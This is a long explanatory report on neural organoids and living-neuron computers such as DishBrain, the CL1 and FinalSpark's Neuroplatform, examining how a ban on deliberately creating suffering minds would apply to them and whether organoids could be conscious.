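# Neural organoids and living-neuron computers under a ban on creating suffering minds

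## Neural organoids and the ban in question

A neural organoid, or brain organoid, is a small piece of living tissue that a laboratory grows from human stem cells and that resembles part of the developing brain. It contains neurons, the cells that carry electrical signals through a nervous system, and several types of supporting cells. Researchers use this tissue to study how a human brain forms, which otherwise happens out of sight in the womb. Newspapers often call it a "mini-brain", a name that many in the field now find annoying, according to Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*.

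Human pain depends on the brain, so people may worry that lab-grown neural tissue, unlike lab-grown kidney tissue, might one day feel. One possible response is a flat ban: "no one may ever deliberately create a mind that suffers". What the ban would forbid depends on facts about the tissue, so those facts come first.

### Growing the tissue

Most organoids start with an adult donor's skin, hair or blood. Laboratories return these cells to an early state, in which they are called induced pluripotent stem cells and can become almost any tissue in the body. Shinya Yamanaka developed the method about twenty years ago and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2012. Before then human stem cells came from embryos, and some laboratories still use embryonic lines. A few grow organoids from fetal brain tissue that women donated after a termination, according to *Neural organoids*, a 2026 expert report from Britain's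 Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Whatever the source, the organoid carries the donor's genes.

Lancaster, Renner and colleagues (2013) launched the field in its present form with *Cerebral organoids model human brain development and microcephaly*. They let stem cells gather into small clumps, derived from these the embryonic tissue that gives rise to the nervous system, and set it in droplets of gel that served as scaffolding. They then moved the droplets to a spinning vessel, which improved the supply of nutrients. Cells with a neural identity appeared within 8 to 10 days and distinct brain regions within 20 to 30. The team added no growth factors to steer the tissue towards particular brain regions, relying instead on the cells to signal to one another and sort themselves into layers and regions, somewhat as they do in an embryo.

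All 35 tissues the team examined had areas resembling the dorsal cortex (the upper part of the brain's folded outer sheet). Of these, 25 also had choroid plexus (which makes the fluid around the brain), 12 had tissue of the lower forebrain, and 4 had some retina. The neurons were active. Calcium surged in individual cells, more often when the researchers added glutamate, a signalling chemical, and less strongly when they added a toxin that blocks nerve impulses.

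An organoid that develops this way is called unguided. To make a guided one, a laboratory gives the young tissue particular signalling molecules on a schedule of weeks or months to push it towards a single region, such as cortex or spinal cord. The guided approach is older. Undark traces it to Yoshiki Sasai, who turned embryonic stem cells into cortical tissue in 2008, before the word "organoid" caught on.

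An assembloid is two or more organoids joined so that their neurons connect. Several groups made the first ones in 2017. Most now have two to four parts, according to Stanford's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, which reports on an international conference at Asilomar, California, in November 2025. Stimulating one part sends a signal through the others in turn.

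A flat culture is a thin layer of neurons on a surface, with no brain regions. Specialists agreed in 2022 that an organoid must organise itself, include multiple cell types and show some of the structure and function of the organ it models, so a flat culture does not qualify. DishBrain, an early living-neuron computer, used a flat culture, while some later systems use organoids.

### Medical uses

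Microcephaly, in which the brain stays much too small, was the first disease researchers modelled with neural organoids. Mice with the relevant mutations had not shown the severe reduction in brain size seen in patients. Lancaster and colleagues grew organoids from a patient's reprogrammed cells and found neurons forming too early, which could explain the small brain because a stem cell stops dividing once it becomes a neuron. Other groups have since used organoids to study Zika infection in pregnancy, the brain cancer glioblastoma and Parkinson's disease, and to screen existing drugs against Alzheimer's. *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells*, a 2026 review, adds autism and schizophrenia to the list. The Nuffield Council reports researchers' caution that it is too early to know how well such young tissue can model the diseases of old age.

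Timothy syndrome is probably the best example of what the method can do. It is a rare, severe genetic disorder. *Deciphering the physiopathology of neurodevelopmental disorders using brain organoids* gives patients' average lifespan as two and a half years, with lethal heart arrhythmia as the most common cause of death. Patients who live longer may have intellectual disability or autism. A mutation in a single gene, CACNA1C, causes the disorder. The gene encodes part of a channel that lets calcium into cells, and the faulty channel lets in too much.

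Nobody could watch what this does to a fetal brain. In 2017 Fikri Birey and colleagues made organoids from patients' cells, some resembling the upper forebrain and some the lower, and joined them into assembloids. Normally, inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, arise in the lower part and migrate to the upper. Live imaging showed that this migration went wrong in the patients' assembloids, as the review *Brain assembloid* describes, and nimodipine, a drug that blocks the same calcium channel, corrected it. The group later found that the calcium flow changed how far a neuron moved in each jump but not the number of jumps. According to the Nuffield Council, a drug that restored normal migration in assembloids is now being tested for safety in animals, in preparation for clinical trials.

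So a rule that accidentally covered assembloids would sacrifice concrete benefits. Regulators and funders are also encouraging wider use of organoids. The US Food and Drug Administration announced in April 2025 that it would promote them as an alternative to animals in drug safety tests. In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health committed $87 million to a centre for standardising organoid methods.

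### Size and age

At a month old, the organoids in Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University are about a millimetre wide. Those of Lancaster and colleagues reached up to 4 millimetres within two months and then stopped growing. Their size is limited because organoids have no blood vessels. Oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from the surrounding liquid, and cells in the core die because too little reaches them. When researchers transplanted human organoids into the brains of mice (2018) and newborn rats (2022), the tissue acquired a blood supply from the host and matured further.

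A typical organoid contains several million brain cells, including cells other than neurons, according to the Nuffield Council. Larger organoids have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, according to the Asilomar report. A human brain has nearly 90 billion, roughly 45,000 to 90,000 times as many. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, thinks architecture matters more than the number of neurons. Undark explains his point by saying that nobody would mistake a broom closet or a stairwell for a skyscraper. Organoids are also developmentally immature. Most protocols yield cells that resemble those in the cortex of a second-trimester fetus, according to the 2026 review *Old enough to be a model*.

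Published figures for how long an organoid can live include nearly two years, more than five years and seven years, mostly because they date from different times. In 2013, Lancaster and colleagues had kept theirs alive for up to ten months. In 2021, a team from UCLA and Stanford reported a record of 694 days, which fits the "nearly two years" in the Asilomar report. That team's paper, *Long-term maturation of human cortical organoids matches key early postnatal transitions*, showed that at 250 to 300 days, organoids reached stages typical of the period after birth.

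The five-year figure comes from a study that Irene Faravelli, Noelia Antón-Bolaños and colleagues in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard published in *Nature* on August 19, 2026 (full reference in NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock*). The team sampled 34 organoids at eight points between six months and five years, according to Harvard FAS's *Lab-grown brain ‘organoids’ set longevity record*. After the team submitted its results, some cultures reached the age of seven. The accounts differ slightly on what happened to these cultures. According to Harvard FAS, the laboratory still has seven-year-old organoids, but according to Scientific American's *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains*, the team continued some cultures for two more years and then ended the experiment. The seven-year figure is credible, but the published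 measurements stop at five years.

An organoid's survival is also a poor guide to the health of its neurons. Arlotta said in The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* that neurons in the long-lived organoids began to lose their signals at about one year and kept declining. "The neurons were suffering," she said. Her team then moved a new set of organoids, 70 days old, into a liquid that favours electrical activity. After a year these had more neurons, more mature connections and stronger network activity than organoids in the ordinary liquid, and they were still firing in bursts at two years. The oldest organoids are therefore not the most active ones, and nobody has yet shown five years of vigorous activity in a dish.

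Another result from the same study complicates any rule that uses a culture's age as a safety limit. The team mixed immature cells from nine-month-old organoids with others from 15-day-old ones. The older cells skipped the early stages and within two weeks produced cell types that normally appear at about two months. Arlotta wants to use this shortcut to reach late stages of development without waiting years.

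### Consciousness, sentience, nociception and suffering

A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is for a person smelling coffee and presumably is not for the cup. Sentience is the capacity for feelings that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as pleasure and pain. At least in principle, a being could be conscious without being sentient, for example if it saw colours but felt nothing about them or anything else. The Nuffield Council defines sentience similarly, as a capacity for feelings such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy.

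Nociception is the detection and signalling of harmful stimuli, and it can occur without felt pain. A hand jerks back from a hot pan before the pain arrives, and a surgeon's scalpel sets off the same nerve signals in a patient under general anaesthesia, who feels nothing. Suffering is felt experience that is bad for the one who has it. By that definition, Arlotta's neurons suffered only in the sense that they deteriorated, unless someone can show that the tissue felt its decline. The definition sets no minimum intensity, so even mild discomfort counts as suffering.

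### The text of the ban

The rule under examination is that *no one may ever deliberately create a mind that suffers*. It is a working text, worded so that each term can be tested against real tissue, and is not law anywhere. Existing law may not cover the subject at all. In Britain, the Human Tissue Act 2004 does not cover material that laboratories make from human cells outside the body, so no statute governs the creation of an organoid as such, and no regulator is clearly responsible for it.

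The ban's purpose is better served if "mind" means whatever can suffer, even though the word then adds nothing to "suffers". If a mind had to have thoughts, memories and some sense of itself, the ban would not cover tissue that could feel pain and do nothing else. That seems wrong, because bare pain is exactly what the ban is meant to prevent. But the broader reading leaves it unclear how to count minds. Four organoids in one assembloid might make up one subject of experience, or several, or none. An organoid inside a rat's brain has joined an animal that could already feel. In the 2022 experiment the human tissue responded to stimulation and could influence the rat's behaviour, and it is not obvious whether researchers who do this have created a mind or altered one.

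Taken literally, the present tense of "suffers" would also let a laboratory make a sentient organoid as long as it never had a bad experience, which no one knows how to check. Widening the ban to any mind that *can* suffer would make it too broad, because every child can suffer and the ban would forbid people from deliberately having children. Supporters presumably do not intend that, so the ban needs a limit that its wording lacks. The wording also sets no standard of proof. Neuroscientists have no agreed marker of consciousness, let alone of suffering, so someone would have to decide how strong a suspicion must be before the ban applies.

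"Deliberately create" suggests a maker with a plan, which only partly describes organoid work. Kathuria once tried to grow a cluster of one type of nerve cell and ended up with brainstem organoids. If a culture came to feel something as it matured, the researcher would have chosen the cells, the gel and the liquid, but might never have intended or even suspected the feeling. It is also hard to say when the creation happened, since somebody decided to keep a five-year-old organoid alive on each of some 1,800 days after the first. The work also involves many people and organizations, including the donor who gave blood, the bank that stored the stem cells and the company that sold the reprogramming kit.

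The word "ever" rules out an expiry date and, on the natural reading, any exception, even for a treatment for Timothy syndrome. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposed moratorium on research that risks artificial suffering was temporary. Permanence is a lot to ask in a field that has moved this fast. In 2013 Juergen Knoblich, who led the first cerebral organoid study, said in The Scientist's *Lab-Grown Model Brains* that organoids "don't form anything that resembles a neuronal network". By the Asilomar meeting twelve years later, researchers were showing recordings of coordinated firing that suggested working circuits. Better techniques don't make suffering acceptable, so the moral claim behind the ban could stay the same, but the list of tissues it covers would have to change, and the text provides no way to revise that list.

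The wording does not mention material either. If a silicon chip could suffer, the ban would cover it on the same terms as a dish of neurons, binding software companies as well as stem-cell laboratories. This is arguably a strength, because it is hard to see why a bad experience should matter less in silicon. But the evidence differs between the two cases. An organoid is made of the same kinds of cell that human feeling depends on but has no way to report anything, while a chip running a language model can produce fluent complaints but has no living cells.

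## How computers made of living neurons work

In a living-neuron computer, neurons grow on a chip whose electrodes send them signals and record their firing. Ordinary software then turns that firing into a move in a video game or a guess at a letter. One company sells these machines for $35,000 each, and another gives researchers access to living organoids over the internet.

How much the neurons contribute to the computing is relevant to the ban. Tissue that only passes signals along gives little reason to suspect a mind, but tissue that changes its behaviour to avoid certain signals at least slightly resembles an animal avoiding something unpleasant, whether or not the tissue feels pain. The published experiments support a modest amount of learning, far less than the publicity implies, and in the most famous demonstration software may have done most of the learning.

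### The closed loop

A neuron fires by producing a brief electrical pulse, or spike. A nearby electrode can detect that pulse, and it can also deliver a small pulse that makes the neurons around it fire. A chip with many electrodes, called a multielectrode array, can therefore record signals from a culture of neurons and send signals to it.

A task runs as a cycle that repeats many times a second:

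1. Software encodes the state of the task, for instance the position of a ball, as electrical pulses. The code can lie in which electrodes deliver the pulses, how often or how strongly.
2. The pulses make some neurons fire, and the activity spreads through the connections that the cells have grown among themselves.
3. Software counts the spikes at chosen electrodes and decodes them into an action, such as moving a paddle up.
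4. The action changes the task, so the next pulses are different. Many set-ups add a feedback signal after a success or a failure.

The last step closes the loop, so that the neurons' activity affects the stimulation they receive next. In an open-loop experiment, researchers only stimulate the neurons and record the response.

Training is the hard part. In *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*, Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024) describe it as minimising an error L = f(O, E), where E is the desired output and O is the actual output. The actual output, O = T(I, S), depends on the input I and the network's internal parameters S. In a silicon network, the programmer knows the function T and can adjust every number in S. In a culture of neurons, T is unknown and keeps changing, and nobody can set the connections one by one, so researchers have to search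 for patterns of stimulation that push the tissue towards the right output.

### DishBrain and Pong

Around 1999, Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech began using cultured rat neurons to control robots (Buntz, 2026, *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*). In 2004, Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida used 25,000 rat neurons to fly a simulated F-22. The Melbourne company Cortical Labs worked with several universities to build DishBrain, the system that made the field famous. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes how DishBrain played a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a bouncing ball.

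The team spread about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, or about a million cells grown from human stem cells, in a flat layer on each chip. Mouse cultures were firing in step by around day 10, while the main type of human culture needed about 80 days. The chip had about 26,000 electrodes on 8 square millimetres and could record from 1,024 of them at once. Only eight delivered pulses. Each of the eight stood for a position of the ball relative to the paddle, and the pulses came faster when the ball was closer.

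| Signal | Electrodes | Voltage | Pulses per second | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the ball | The one matching the position | 75 mV | 4 at the far wall, rising to 40 at the paddle | Throughout play |
| After a hit | All eight together | 75 mV | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| After a miss | Random ones, at random times | 150 mV | 5 | 4 seconds, then 4 seconds of silence |

After a miss, the ball restarted in a random direction. Every 10 milliseconds the software counted the spikes recorded by two groups of electrodes, and moved the paddle up if one group had more and down if the other did. Cultures rarely fire evenly, so the software also scaled the two groups' activity towards a common level. It did no other weighting, which strengthens the experiment because any learning had to happen in the cells.

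An electrode can register a pulse from the chip as a spike from a neuron, in which case the stimulation rather than the neurons would steer the paddle. The team's early method of screening out these false spikes did not work well, so they replaced it with one that ignored all motor readings whenever the chip sent a pulse.

The main comparison covered 399 sessions, and in 239 of them neurons played with the full set of signals. The other 160 were controls: chips with liquid and no cells, living cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. The team compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining fifteen. Only the cultures that received the signals improved, and by the end both mouse and human neurons had longer rallies than every control group. Human kidney cells, which produce no spikes,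 showed no learning either. The team did not randomise the sessions or blind the experimenters to the condition, reasoning that software ran everything.

Cultures of human neurons started out worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. Play was also poor in absolute terms. According to *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, a critical post on the blog Cognitive Wonderland, the average rally rose from between 0.7 and 0.9 hits to between 1.0 and 1.1. The paddle missed the opening ball in about 50 to 55% of rallies by chance and in about 48 to 50% after learning. A programmer could write the right rule in one line: if the "above you" electrode is active, go up. Following it would probably give near-perfect play, because the ball seems to move more slowly than the paddle.

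A follow-up of 486 sessions tested whether feedback mattered. One set of cultures got the signals in the table. Another got silence of the same length after a miss, before the ball restarted. In a third condition the ball bounced off the back wall, so the neurons still received signals about its position but no signal marked a miss. Only the cultures with full feedback improved significantly over a session. Those with silence did somewhat better than those with no feedback. This is the best evidence in the paper that the closed loop had an effect, since every condition included the same information about the ball.

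The cultures seemed to start learning from scratch in each new session, and the team found no robust improvement from day to day.

### Why random pulses might teach a dish anything

A flat culture of neurons can't be rewarded with food as a rat can, so Cortical Labs based its substitute for a reward on the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston that treats living systems as minimising surprise.

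Surprise has an exact meaning here. If a system gives a signal o the probability p(o), the surprise of receiving it is −ln p(o). A signal with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6. Working out p(o) would mean considering every possible cause of the signal, which is usually impossible, so the theory uses a stand-in called variational free energy:

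F = −ln p(o) + D

D measures how far the system's "beliefs" about the causes of the signal are from the best ones it could have. A belief here is a probability distribution that the network's state encodes, and it doesn't imply thought. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. A system can lower F by improving its beliefs, which shrinks D, or by acting on the world so that less surprising signals arrive.

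Random pulses have no pattern, so the neurons cannot learn to predict them. They can only avoid the pulses, which in DishBrain they do by hitting the ball. Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, compares the unpredictable input to reaching for a can of drink that sometimes turns into a chicken and sometimes into a firework.

To test the idea, Kagan and colleagues measured the entropy of the neurons' firing, roughly how disordered it was, as a proxy for average surprise. Entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses, as the theory predicts. But silence after a miss raised entropy more than random pulses did, yet the cultures learned less from it. They call their results supportive but not conclusive.

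A more ordinary explanation is that regular pulses after a hit could have stabilised the connections that produced the hit, while random pulses after a miss could have disrupted the ones that produced the miss. Connections between neurons tend to strengthen when the cells fire together consistently. The paper also discusses this mechanism and treats it as compatible with the theory. The two signals differed in much more than predictability, because the pulses after a miss had twice the voltage of those after a hit and continued for forty times as long. A cleaner test would have given some cultures a regular pattern after a miss, with the same voltage, rate and duration as the random one.

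None of this settles whether the neurons in the dish have a mind. The free energy principle is supposed to hold for any self-organising system at any scale, including a single cell. If it is right, all living things avoid unpredictable signals, so this behaviour cannot show which of them feel.

### The quarrel over "sentience"

The 2022 paper nevertheless put "sentience" in its title and concluded that a single layer of neurons could "display intelligent and sentient behavior". It defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. This definition doesn't require the capacity for good or bad feelings, which most readers would not guess from the title.

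Thirty neuroscientists challenged the paper's key claim in the same journal and called the scientific community's widespread negative reaction to it legitimate (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*). Judging from the DishBrain team's reply, their concerns included overselling, unsupported terms, missing citations of earlier work, and the danger that misunderstandings would fuel the ethical debate.

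Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant the word to be "deflationary". They wrote that everyday words have technical meanings in the literature on the free energy principle, where "surprise" is a quantity of information and "beliefs" are probability distributions. They noted that they had added an explicit definition after comments on an earlier draft, and that researchers have published at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They also agreed with part of the criticism, and proposed that papers include glossaries, that the field work towards standard terms, and that scientists take care not to introduce misunderstandings into ethical debates.

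An author may define a term, so the reply is fair on that point, but a definition that covers any system with adaptive responses to its inputs would also cover a good deal of ordinary software. The experiment did not test for feeling, so the word "sentience" in the paper's title should not count as evidence under the ban. Kagan now discourages reading the word as a claim about feeling. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, he says the culture is not "anything even as complex as an insect" and compares asking whether it likes a game to asking whether a computer likes its reward function. In a comment published by Britain's Science Media Centre in 2022, an expert described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

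### The CL1 and Doom

Cortical Labs released the CL1, a commercial machine, in 2025. Each unit has a life-support system that keeps human neurons alive on a chip for up to six months. Scientific American reports that a unit can house about 800,000 neurons, while accounts of the machines in use give about 200,000, so the larger figure is probably the maximum. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) gives the price as $35,000 for one unit, or $20,000 per unit when bought as a rack, and the number of electrodes per chip as 59. The Argentine site Info San Pedro reports that remote access costs $300 a week. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, the company has about 40 customers who own a CL1 or pay for access, and 4,000 people on a waiting list.

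Cortical Labs makes much bolder claims on its website than in its papers. It advertises systems that need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks" and says that neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong". In the published experiment, researchers designed the code, the feedback and the read-out, and the neurons made about one hit per rally.

In late February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. The character wandered, fired its weapon and died often. The company's Alon Loeffler says in the video that the cells play "a lot like a beginner". The project grew out of a hackathon with Stanford University, and an independent researcher, Sean Cole, wrote the code.

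Doom produces far more information than a handful of electrodes can deliver, so Cole put a learning algorithm in front of the neurons. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz 2026) describes his code. A software neural network takes in the pixels on the screen and the distances to walls, and chooses how to stimulate the cells. The CL1 delivers the stimulation as pulses and counts the neurons' spikes, which a software decoder converts into actions. The reward signal and all the software training also run on conventional hardware. Cole wrote in a code comment that the CL1 "performs NO computation", by which he seems to mean conventional computation. He also warns in his notes that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it can learn to play the game by itself and bypass the neurons.

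The algorithm has eight channels for influencing the cells, and the cells can produce seven actions: moving in four directions, turning two ways and attacking. Cognitive Wonderland therefore suggests that the algorithm may be choosing the actions itself and using the neurons as an unreliable game controller.

Cole had anticipated the worry and built in a way to replace the spikes with random numbers or zeros. According to the project's documentation on Mintlify, both replacements led to "zero learning", and the version in the video used a very simple decoder, in which the action was a linear function of the spikes. Buntz then ran the code 601 times with no living neurons attached. In the 451 runs on a data-centre processor, the decoder passed a set score in 27% of runs with its intended signal, 7% of runs with noise and 8% of runs with zeros. Results varied a lot with the random starting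 conditions, and the agent never killed an enemy.

Buntz's test rules out a decoder that ignores its input but, as he says, cannot show that neurons learn. Cole's test leaves a gap too. The algorithm might learn to send pulses that amount to "turn left", which the cells pass on with some noise. Cutting the signal would then ruin the play even though the cells had learned nothing. A better test is to freeze the software and see whether play keeps improving. The developers say they froze the encoding network and the reward still rose, but they give no figures. Scientific American reports that the hybrid did better than the algorithm alone. Cognitive Wonderland could find no test in which the algorithm controlled the seven actions directly, and suspects that the algorithm would play better without the cells. No peer-reviewed paper on the Doom project has appeared, so for now the video is weak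 evidence of learning and no evidence of anything more.

### Newer experiments on flat cultures

The company's strongest recent result comes from a much simpler game. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026, revised October 2), a collaboration between Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, human neurons steered through a simulated grid by following a signal that, like a scent, gets stronger towards its source. The team searched for a good code by trying about 1,300 combinations of settings over more than 4,000 hours of real-time play. Twelve combinations produced consistent learning over multiple episodes, and those 12 beat DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, when both had the same number of interactions with the game.

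Fewer than one in a hundred settings worked, and a search that wide will produce some good scores by chance, so an independent laboratory needs to repeat the 12 successful ones on fresh cultures. The comparison also covers only how much a system learns per interaction, not its speed or electricity use. A 2025 paper, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, made a similar comparison with data from DishBrain. Silicon agents look worst in such comparisons because they usually get far more practice. A program can play a simulated game for the equivalent of centuries, while neurons can only play in real time.

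Outside the company, Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln released a preprint in September 2026 that tests the CL1 for reservoir computing. In this approach, researchers send signals to the neurons, which respond in complicated ways, and train only a thin layer of software to interpret the responses. According to Yeni Akit, the group reports that the cells can transform signals non-linearly, as the method requires, and briefly retain a trace of recent inputs. The group also used a CL1 to play the racing game Mario Kart. A member of the group said that training the neurons for the whole task could take days, while training the software layer takes minutes.

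In the group's unpublished follow-up work, the system could still play Mario Kart after training on other tasks. This may not show that the neurons have the lasting memory DishBrain lacked. With reservoir computing, the skill may be stored in the saved software layer, so the neurons would only need to keep responding in roughly the same way.

### Racks of neurons

Cortical Labs has started putting CL1 units into data centres. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026), a facility in Melbourne runs 120 of them, and a rack of 20 began operating in August at the National University of Singapore's medical school. DayOne, a data-centre developer, paid for the Singapore site, where neuroscientist Rickie Patani's team grows the cells. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports that Singapore could have 1,000 units once the permits are granted.

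At 200,000 neurons each, 1,000 units would hold about 200 million neurons, more than 200 times as many as one DishBrain culture. They would still be 1,000 separate networks, because cells in one unit can't grow connections to cells in another. But software could pass signals between the units, which would raise the same problem of counting minds that an assembloid does.

The argument for these buildings is that they would use less energy. According to Nexithon Technologies, nobody involved claims that neurons compute faster than transistors, and nobody has published a benchmark showing that they use less power for a given job. Kagan says that a rack of 30 units uses less than a kilowatt, which is modest for a rack. But the useful measure is power per task, and the CL1 does not yet perform a task that anyone would otherwise pay a data centre to do.

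### Organoids for remote use

FinalSpark, a Swiss company, uses organoids instead of the flat cultures that Cortical Labs uses. Its Neuroplatform keeps them in an incubator on four electrode arrays, with four organoids on each array. Each organoid is a ball of forebrain tissue about half a millimetre across, smaller than those many medical laboratories grow, and sits on eight electrodes. The company moves organoids to the array when they are about 12 weeks old. At first they survived there for a few hours, but with better plumbing they have lasted up to 100 days. By 2024 the company had used more than 1,000 organoids in four years. Local law did not require ethical approval because the company used commercially available cell lines.

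In one of two experiments demonstrating the platform, Jordan and colleagues sent an organoid pulses at 20 per second for half a second and compared where its spontaneous firing was centred before and afterwards. The centre moved, and a simple statistical classifier could use its position to identify, with 95.5% accuracy, whether the organoid had received the pulses. This shows that stimulation leaves a short-term trace, which is still some way from learning a task.

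The other experiment used dopamine, a chemical that brains use in learning from reward. The researchers added dopamine to the liquid in a chemically "caged" form that has no effect until ultraviolet light breaks the cage. Whenever a standard stimulus produced more spikes, software switched on the light to release some dopamine. The number of spikes rose over 240 rounds in five hours. The researchers say that a single run cannot show that the dopamine caused the rise. They aimed to demonstrate a closed loop, and the experiment took 13 lines of code.

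In 2023, 36 academic groups proposed projects, and the company accepted eight. Access was free for research in 2024. *Biocomputing* (2026), an overview of the field, says that nine universities have had free access and that the company also provides access to other researchers. Users write Python code remotely and never handle the tissue.

*Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* describes a system that uses organoids to help a machine read Braille by touch. The system converts recordings from an artificial touch sensor into pulses and sends them to an organoid on the Neuroplatform, and software identifies the letter from the tissue's response. Accuracy was about 61% with one organoid and 83% when the researchers combined the responses of several, which helps because their noise partly cancels out. The loop is open, so the organoid gets no feedback and has no chance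 to improve. The result shows that different inputs produce responses different enough for software to tell apart, as one would expect of any tissue that responds reliably.

In 2023, Feng Guo of Indiana University Bloomington and his colleagues presented Brainoware, which applies reservoir computing to a human brain organoid on a dense electrode array. They used it to recognise speech and predict the behaviour of a non-linear equation, according to the 2026 review *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*. Here too, the trained part is the software that reads the organoid's response.

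Experiments that test whether the organoid itself can learn are rarer. In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids* (2026), Robbins and colleagues gave organoids a pole-balancing task and delivered the training pulses when the task was not running, so the pulses could not be steering the pole directly. That possibility is harder to rule out with DishBrain's design.

### Organoid intelligence

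The larger ambition got its name in 2023 from *Organoid intelligence*, a proposal by Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues. The group was centred on Johns Hopkins University and included members of the DishBrain team. They wanted to scale organoids up from about 50,000 cells to about 10 million, supply the core with nutrients through tiny channels, surround the tissue with electrodes, and train it with feedback. The Baltimore Declaration, which came out of a workshop the group held in February 2022, called on scientists to pursue this work and to address its ethical implications as they did so.

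Smirnova and colleagues base their case for living-neuron computers on energy use and learning. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the fastest supercomputer at the time drew about 21 megawatts, about a million times as much. Jordan and colleagues add that training GPT-3, an early large language model, took roughly 10 gigawatt-hours. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, trained on 160,000 games. A person playing five hours a day would need more than 175 years to play that many.

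Both arguments compare computers with a whole human brain, whose architecture took years of growth and experience to form. An organoid has neither the size nor the structure of a brain, and nobody has shown that it is as efficient. If 30 CL1 units draw about a kilowatt, each uses roughly 33 watts for at most 800,000 neurons. That is more power than a human brain uses, and over 100,000 times as much per neuron. Most of it presumably runs the electronics and the life support, and a bigger culture would spread that power over more cells. But the figure leaves out the power used by the conventional computers that the Doom demonstration needed for training.

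Living networks also have practical drawbacks. Nobody can copy the connections of a culture, whereas a trained silicon network can be copied quickly to a million machines. A CL1's cells also die within about six months, and their replacements would have to be taught any skills again.

Kagan conceded to Scientific American that a pocket calculator would beat him at long division, and he calls biological computing one new tool among others. Hartung, quoted in *Biocomputing*, thinks the experiments are still "so far away" from anything that should occupy ethicists, although an ethicist attends all his laboratory's meetings.

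Living-neuron computers will probably be useful in medicine sooner than in computing, because medical uses don't require the neurons to outperform ordinary computers. Cortical Labs says that neurons respond differently to drugs when they are playing a game than when they sit idle in a dish. If that holds up, a laboratory could give healthy and diseased neurons the same task, add a drug, and check whether the diseased ones improve.

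## Whether a neural organoid could be conscious

Only conscious things can suffer, so tissue that cannot be conscious falls outside the ban, even if it lives a long time or learns to play Pong. Andrea Lavazza wrote in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* (2020) that most scientists working with organoids were convinced that the tissue had not developed consciousness and could not.

The usual reasons for thinking that organoids aren't conscious are that they lack connections between the thalamus and the cortex, that they have no body or senses, and that nothing in them represents anything. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, the philosophers Croxford and Bayne (2024) give the most careful defence of the last two points. They discuss "disembodied" organoids, which receive no sensory signals and cannot act. They argue that the possibility of such an organoid being conscious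 is too remote to justify precautions, though they don't claim to have proved it impossible.

### Missing parts

The thalamus is a pair of structures deep in the brain that most sensory signals pass through on their way to the cortex, which sends signals back. Many neuroscientists think human consciousness depends on this two-way signaling, partly because damage to the thalamus can leave a patient in a vegetative state even when much of the cortex survives. An organoid that resembles only cortex has no thalamus and so lacks this signaling.

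This argument works well for most existing organoids but is weak for organoids in general, because laboratories can add the missing part. In 2019 Yangfei Xiang and colleagues joined thalamic and cortical organoids, and nerve fibres grew in both directions between them. *Applications of brain organoids in neurodevelopment and neurological diseases*, a review, lists this result among several that reproduce steps in the wiring of a fetal brain. But fibres that reach their target are still far from forming the organised circuits of an adult brain, and a thalamus with no eyes or ears attached has little to pass on.

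The philosopher Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, notes that current organoids lack a working brainstem, the stalk at the base of the brain that keeps the rest of it awake. In this they resemble a brain-dead human, who people agree is not sentient. The comparison isn't exact, because the cortex of a brain-dead patient is usually inactive too, while the cortex-like tissue in an organoid fires. Laboratories can also grow tissue that resembles the midbrain and hindbrain, although nobody has shown that it works as a brainstem does. Birch finds scepticism appropriate only for current organoids, and he sees "troubling early warning signs" that research may create sentient ones in the near future.

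### No body and no senses

Some philosophers hold that experience is an interaction between an organism and its surroundings, much as digestion involves food and a body as well as a stomach. On that view, a brain in a jar could go through all the right internal states and experience nothing. This would rule out conscious organoids, but Croxford and Bayne don't rely on it because many of their colleagues reject the view and because it doesn't easily account for dreams and mental images.

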